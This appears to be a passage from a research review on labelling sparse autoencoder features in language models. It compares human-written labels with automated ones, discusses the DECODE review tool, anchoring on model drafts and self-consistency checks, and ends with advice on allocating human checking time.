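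The gap between the default labels and the best ones is too large to be due to chance. With 150 judgements per method, however, the three-answer difference between SAEExplainer and Claude could well be chance.

The test included no human-written labels, so we can't tell whether an expert would score higher or lower than 43.67. Human labels might also be at a disadvantage because they can be much shorter. SAEExplainer's label for the Dart feature names a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts, any of which could help a reader spot the right text. Liu and Han's annotators often use only two or three words. A label like "Gaming language" might do worse on the test but still be easier to read in a list of fifty components.

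The annotators didn't rate how clear the labels were, either. Their task measures whether a label helps someone pick out an activating text, which is probably the kind of clarity that matters more to someone using features to audit a model. Someone drawing a circuit diagram may care more about a label they can understand quickly.

### Where human inspection faulted public labels

While comparing ICA components with SAE features, Liu and Han found two public labels that they thought were wrong or incomplete. For each component in a small sample, they looked up the SAE feature with the most similar direction and compared the two labels.

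One of these was F9501, the Gemma feature with the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement". The matching ICA component had the label "Female-centered narrative", with a high confidence grade. The evidence against the public label is three sentences about people's passions, on which the feature's values were 99.5, 77.0 and 40.75.

These values give some support to the human label, but less than they seem to. Changing the woman who likes books, travel, beauty and cheese to a man lowered the value by 22.5. Changing his interests to cars, football and video games lowered it by another 36.25, so the interests mattered more than the pronoun. The feature may respond to stereotypically female interests, or to something else in the first list, such as beauty or food. Testing a sentence about a woman who likes cars, football and video games would help distinguish these possibilities.

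Liu and Han also did not directly test the public label, "encouragement", because all three of their sentences describe somebody's enthusiasm and are therefore mildly positive. They could have tried an encouraging sentence, such as "You're doing great, keep going", and a gloomy sentence about a woman. If the feature responded strongly to the gloomy sentence and weakly to the encouraging one, the case against the public label would be much stronger.

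The other case is F29658, a GPT-2 Small feature that Neuronpedia described as responding to numbers and symbols in mathematics or programming. Liu and Han say that it also responds to repeated or template-like text outside code, which would make the public label too narrow. But the only passage they print for the feature, a line of dialogue from a game's source code followed by an identifier full of digits, fits Neuronpedia's label.

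The human label in this comparison, "Conditional repetition", is also weak. Liu and Han's own annotators graded it "low", meaning that it explains only part of what the ICA component does. It was also written for a different direction. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.75 (1 would mean they were identical), or an angle of about 41 degrees. They can easily respond to different texts, so a good label for one may be a poor label for the other.

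The two cases show how human inspection can raise doubts about a public label, and the label for F9501 is a reasonable example of one that needs more testing. The cases don't show how often public labels are wrong, because Liu and Han selected these two as illustrations. They also don't show that human labels are more reliable, because nobody compared human and automated labels with equal effort on both sides.

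### Labels in other languages

Karne tested automated labels more systematically, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. If a feature responds to a sentence in one alphabet but not the other, the difference can't be due to meaning.

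The test used features from Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing a topic or meaning and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. Karne checked how often each feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels in the table.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
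|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In the deepest layer tested, features missed more than a third of the sentences in Serbian Cyrillic, compared with about one in fourteen reworded English sentences. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of language most common in the model's training data.

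The features still carried a good deal of meaning across languages. In layer 53, they were inactive on unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences 96.3% of the time, so 34.6% is far from a complete failure.

It's less clear that the automated labels cause the misses. Labels from a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave similar results. The results were also similar without the requirement that labels describe a topic or meaning, which had excluded features with labels about spelling or formatting. The miss rates therefore depend mainly on the features. A human expert who labeled the same feature "Olympic athletes" would have been wrong about the same Serbian sentence.

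Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples, but the missed sentence contained the concept named by the label in only 58%. One feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, though the label gives little reason to expect a response in any language. Labels like this were already incomplete in English, and the Serbian test happened to reveal it. Karne made these judgements alone and could see which alphabet each miss involved, so the percentages are rough.

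The prompts that Liu and Han print from their audit are in English, apart from a few nonsense words, so we can't tell from the audit whether their labels would do better. An expert might write "Olympic athletes, mainly in English", but only if they thought to test several languages. Some annotators do record this, as in the "multiple languages" note on one of Marks and colleagues' "plural nouns" features. To compare human and automated labels fairly, researchers would need both kinds for the same features, and would have to give the people and the language models examples from the same languages.

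### Which labels are right about a feature's role?

A label can predict a feature's activations and still be wrong about what the feature does. In an early sign of this problem, Bricken and colleagues' automated scores from 2023 were higher for the shuffled network's features, even though the tokens those features promote make no sense.

A correct label can also get a bad score. EleutherAI ran its pipeline on the features that help Pythia-70M predict a person's profession from a biography. One of them, in layer 4, is active on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. Llama found no pattern in the activating examples, then revised its explanation to mention female pronouns because the feature promotes "her", "she" and "herself". EleutherAI gives the true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". That label would score badly on detection because it doesn't describe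 the texts that activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for features like this. They raise the feature's value while the model writes, then use another language model to test whether the label is more likely given the resulting text than given text written without the change. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can make a model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe but tell us little.

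*SAEExplainer* uses a multiple-choice version. A language model reads a label and three sets of texts, one written with the labelled feature amplified and two with random features amplified, and picks the set that fits the label. Guessing would give 33%. The five kinds of automated label scored between 60% and 68% in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, but between 33% and 40% in layer 22, where they gave almost no information about how the features affect the output.

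Human labels are not automatically better here. Liu and Han's annotators don't look at the tokens a component promotes, so even their best labels describe only when the component is active. Marks and colleagues' experts wrote some labels, such as "promotes plural verbs", that describe an effect on the output, which this multiple-choice test could check.

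## Dividing the labelling between people and models

Even a quick human check of every label in an ordinary SAE would take weeks. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system for finding faulty automated labels, and timed three interpretability researchers using it. The researchers made 138, 167 and 168 judgements in 127, 112 and 132 minutes, averaging less than a minute per judgement. At a minute each, checking all 16,384 of the SAE's features once would take 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and cost about $19,000 at the researchers' rate of $70 an hour.

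These experts were only judging labels that language models had already written. Writing a label and testing it on new sentences takes longer. People could not do either for every feature in the larger collections. Liu and Han point out that Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, has tens of millions of features. At a minute each, ten million would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. So models have to do most of the labelling, and researchers have to decide which parts to do themselves.

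### Judging a label in three stages

Before a DECODE expert starts work, three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each explain every feature. Each explanation then gets three scores. Llama assigns two of them, detection and fuzzing. The third compares the explanation's meaning with that of each passage, using lists of numbers that represent the texts, and needs no language model as a judge.

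DECODE also measures how far the three explanations agree. A program splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each model has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. The consensus score is:

*S* = (1/3) Σ *W*ₖ (*m*ₖ − 1) / 2

Here *m*ₖ is the number of models with a phrase in group *k*, and *W*ₖ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Suppose one model writes "missing items" and "legal text", the second writes "absent things", and the third writes "absence" and "negation". The three phrases about absence form a group with a weight of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. The other two phrases match no others and add nothing to the score, which is 2/3. A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since all three models may have overlooked the same pattern.

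The expert then answers up to three questions:

1. **Does the SAE split a concept arbitrarily?** The expert compares pairs of features with similar directions. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and its neighbour only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each feature's explanation was accurate, so the problem was visible only when the expert read both sets of examples together.
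2. **Is the explanation adequate?** It should fit all the activating examples and distinguish them from other text.
3. **If not, where does the failure come from?** The explanations may have missed a pattern, or the examples may not have one.

The answers put each feature in one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | SAE |
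| Well-explained | The explanations match the pattern in the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | Explanations |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic, field or tone | Explanations |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |

The categories are useful because they suggest different repairs. A better prompt might fix an explanation that missed a word ending, but it can't fix a feature that responds to unrelated texts. "Noisy activation" is the riskiest verdict, because the expert may have missed the pattern. The Pythia feature that promotes "her" and "she" would probably be put in this category, since its activating examples show no pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their output, and features with several meanings, may need a category of their own.

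### Spreading the judgements to other features

After the expert has judged some examples, a classifier assigns categories to the remaining features. For single features, it uses 11 numbers that summarise the explanation scores, how much the explanations agree with each other, and the feature's activations. These numbers don't include the text of the passages. The method therefore assumes that features with similar numbers have the same problem, which may be false. For example, an explanation that misses a word ending and one that misses a legal topic could both have low scores and agree little with the other explanations of their features.

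The table shows how many features each expert put in each category by hand, followed by the total after the classifier had finished.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well-explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
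| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

Between 45% and 51% of features came out as well-explained, and noisy activation was by far the most common failure for all three experts. The experts' totals differed most for missed syntax and missed context. Expert 2's total included 17 times as many missed-syntax features as Expert 1's, though Expert 2 had labelled only six by hand and Expert 1 three.

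With so few manual labels, one mistake can affect many features. Expert 1's 731 missed-context features rest on two manual labels, so if one was a mistake, half the evidence for the category was wrong. The classifier also learns how strict an expert is and applies that standard to the whole dictionary. The experts' judgements had kappas of 0.48 to 0.66, and they differed mainly in how readily they called a feature well-explained rather than noisy.

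Kim and colleagues checked some of the propagated labels, and the results were poor. They prepared reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one author labelled these features separately, without seeing the experts' answers. The author then read Claude's reasons before choosing the final category. This took about eight hours, or two minutes a feature.

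They compared the labels using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One expert's manual labels | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert's propagated labels | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One expert's manual and propagated labels together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Automatic rule based on scores, with no expert | 0.36 |
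| All three experts' labels pooled | 0.62 |

The propagated labels may be better on ordinary features than this test suggests, because much of the reference set consists of ambiguous cases that DECODE deliberately shows to experts. The reference answers are also one author's interpretation, which Claude's reasons may have influenced. A random sample of propagated labels would be a fairer test, and Expert 1 suggested adding one to the system.

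The pooled score of 0.62 is less encouraging than it looks because it is based only on hand-made labels. Someone had judged every feature in the reference set by hand, so none of the pooled labels there were propagated. The three experts would still depend on their classifiers for the other 16,151 features.

The share of well-explained features should also be treated with caution. DECODE automatically marks features as needing revision if their average score is below a threshold, and Kim and colleagues chose the default threshold partly to make the two groups roughly equal. If the experts kept that default, it may partly explain why the share was close to half. An expert who judged 150 random features by hand could estimate the share to within about eight percentage points, in roughly the time these sessions took. That wouldn't categorise every feature, but the propagated categories are too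 unreliable to use for individual features anyway.

### When a model writes the first draft

In a simpler arrangement, a model drafts all the labels and people correct them. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used this arrangement in *BEHAVIORBOX*, which compares pairs of language models. Their SAE features are groups of words in context that one model predicts better than the other. The features therefore don't describe a single model's internal activity, but the labelling task is similar.

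Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks at up to 20 of the words that most strongly activate a feature, decides whether they form a coherent group, and writes a label. In a second round, it scores the label and can replace it. Tjuatja and Neubig then rewrite labels that are slightly wrong and discard features whose labels they can't repair, for instance because fewer than ten examples fit. They don't review features that Claude has rejected as incoherent, so nobody checks those features for patterns Claude missed.

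They also remove examples that don't fit the label, which can change the finding. A feature qualified for labelling if the median difference between the two models' probabilities was more than 0.1, or the median difference between their log-probabilities was more than 1. One qualifying feature has a label about landscapes and people's interactions with natural and cultivated environments. After the removals, both of its median differences were only 0.003. The two Llama models predict the words that fit this label almost equally well, so the words that didn't fit must have supplied much of the original difference. The published table gives the recalculated figures, but someone who read only the label would think one model was better at describing landscapes.

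In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) study features that come from the weights a model uses to compute logits. The evidence for each label is a list of vocabulary tokens. For example, a feature with "mosquito", "flea" and "malaria" near the top of its list has a label about insects. A language model drafts the labels, and one author checked only the 99 that appear in the paper's figures, which cover 91 different features. The author found that 85 were readable and the other 14 described only the form of tokens, such as single capital letters.

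The author also checked whether each feature supported the interpretation of its figure, and 66 of the 99 did. A feature could fail this check even if its label was accurate. For example, in a sentence about a jury's verdict, a feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the logit for "guilty". The author didn't count it as support because it gave readers little information about the legal meaning of "guilty".

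Checking only the displayed features makes sense if the labels are meant to explain the figures. But the dictionary behind the main examples has 65,536 features, and the displayed ones contribute heavily to examples that the researchers selected. The 85 readable labels therefore don't show how often the model's drafts would be good for the other features.

### Anchoring on the draft

People who see a draft first tend to accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. In the main experiment, a theme counted as chosen if at least three of five workers picked it. By that measure, workers without suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested, while workers who saw the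 suggestions chose 81% to 87%.

The suggestions saved no time, though the assisted workers also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted workers felt more confident. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted answers to evaluate GPT-4, its average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed. A study that measures the accuracy of automated feature labels by asking people to approve them could exaggerate their quality in the same way. Experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but the experiment didn't test experts.

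The DECODE sessions offer weak evidence that experts can be anchored too. Expert 2 read the models' shared phrases before the activating examples. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate. The expert then looked more closely, saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. This happened with three features. The two experts who read the examples first had no such reversals, but three people are too few to show that the order made the difference.

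In this case, anchoring made the expert too strict, because the shared phrase led them to search for a particular word and miss paraphrases of it. Anchoring on a draft can therefore cause false rejections as well as false approvals.

A simple safeguard is to hide the draft until the person has made a first judgement. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), who labelled texts for attributes of the speaker, saw the model's answer only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. The model had sometimes caught clues that people missed, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian. The same procedure would work for feature labels, but the person would have to write each label from scratch, which would lose much of the time a draft saves.

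### A model that agrees with itself

Researchers can also have a model repeat the check, which costs much less than hiring a second expert. He's team had GPT-5.6 Sol classify each of the 91 features three times as coherent, mixed, or mere token forms. The model received the top 20 tokens for each feature but not the author's labels or ratings. Its classification was the same in all three runs for 93.4% of the features.

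The majority answer matched the author's rating for only 81.8% of the 99 appearances in the figures. Most features were in one category, so agreement by chance would have been high, and kappa, which corrects for this, is roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The author isn't necessarily right where the two differ, but the 93.4% doesn't show which is right, because the three runs used the same model, prompt and order of features, and a mistake caused by any of these could appear in all three.

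Larger studies of text labelling show that this kind of consistency can be misleading. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They varied whether the model answered the two questions together, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

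| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model and task design, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different task design | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

The share of the same tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) found that five runs of a Qwen model rated documents almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.994, but warns that this doesn't show the ratings measure the right thing. Judging hate speech is more subjective than judging whether a list of tokens is coherent, so the gaps for feature labels might be smaller. A better test of the *Sparse Readout Prism* labels would vary the prompt, the order and the model, and have a second person rate the features without seeing the drafts.

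### Where to spend a person's time

People should spend some of their time checking a random sample of features, because only a random sample can show how often the automated labels are wrong overall. In *Less is Enough* (2026), GPT-4o-mini selected SAE features relevant to tasks such as detecting toxic text, and two annotators checked a random sample of its choices. They both confirmed 84% to 86% as relevant. This measures how often the model was wrong about the features it chose. To estimate how many relevant features it missed, the annotators would also have needed to check a sample of the features it rejected.

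People are especially useful for checking features that have good automated scores but may have no real pattern. In Kim and colleagues' reference set, the automatic rule found only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well-explained. Across their sessions, the experts found 67% to 87% of the noisy features, including those identified through propagated labels. They were worse than the rule at recognising well-explained features, finding 55% to 75% of them compared with 84%. Having people look only at low-scoring features would therefore be a mistake, because many of the noisy features they are good at finding have passed the automatic check.

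If a classifier will extend a person's labels to other features, the best features for the person to label depend on how many they can label. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) found that, for image classification, it is best to label typical examples when labels are few and unusual ones when there are many. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) cites evidence that, with few labels, choosing the cases a classifier is least sure about can be much worse than choosing at random, presumably because its estimates of uncertainty aren't yet reliable. In line with these findings, DECODE starts with 20 or 30 typical cases, then moves to cases near the classifier's boundary, and finally to cases where other classifiers disagree with it. However, the evidence comes from images with known categories, and this order didn't prevent the poor propagated labels in DECODE.

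A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for choosing which cases people should review. Reiter's team found that it tracked the model's agreement with its own repeated answers more closely than its agreement with people. A model can be confident and consistent but wrong, and people who reviewed only low-confidence labels would never see those errors.

In the DECODE study, labelling more features by hand corrected more labels than getting second opinions, though second opinions are worth getting on borderline cases. When Kim and colleagues pooled the three experts' work, replacing propagated labels with manual ones corrected a net 158 labels in the reference set, counted across the three sessions. Majority voting on the 33 features that several experts had judged corrected a net nine more.

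Finally, a person should check every feature that a conclusion depends on, and spend longest on those that need a lot of context to activate, since they tend to be harder to label. At two minutes a feature, ten hours would cover about 300 features. A team might check a random sample of 100, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about ten percentage points. The other 200 could be features in its analysis and features whose automated explanations disagree. The team should spend more than two minutes on the most important features, because several labels can fit the same fixed examples. Expert 3 wanted to type new sentences into DECODE to see whether a feature would activate, which is how Liu and Han's annotators test their labels.
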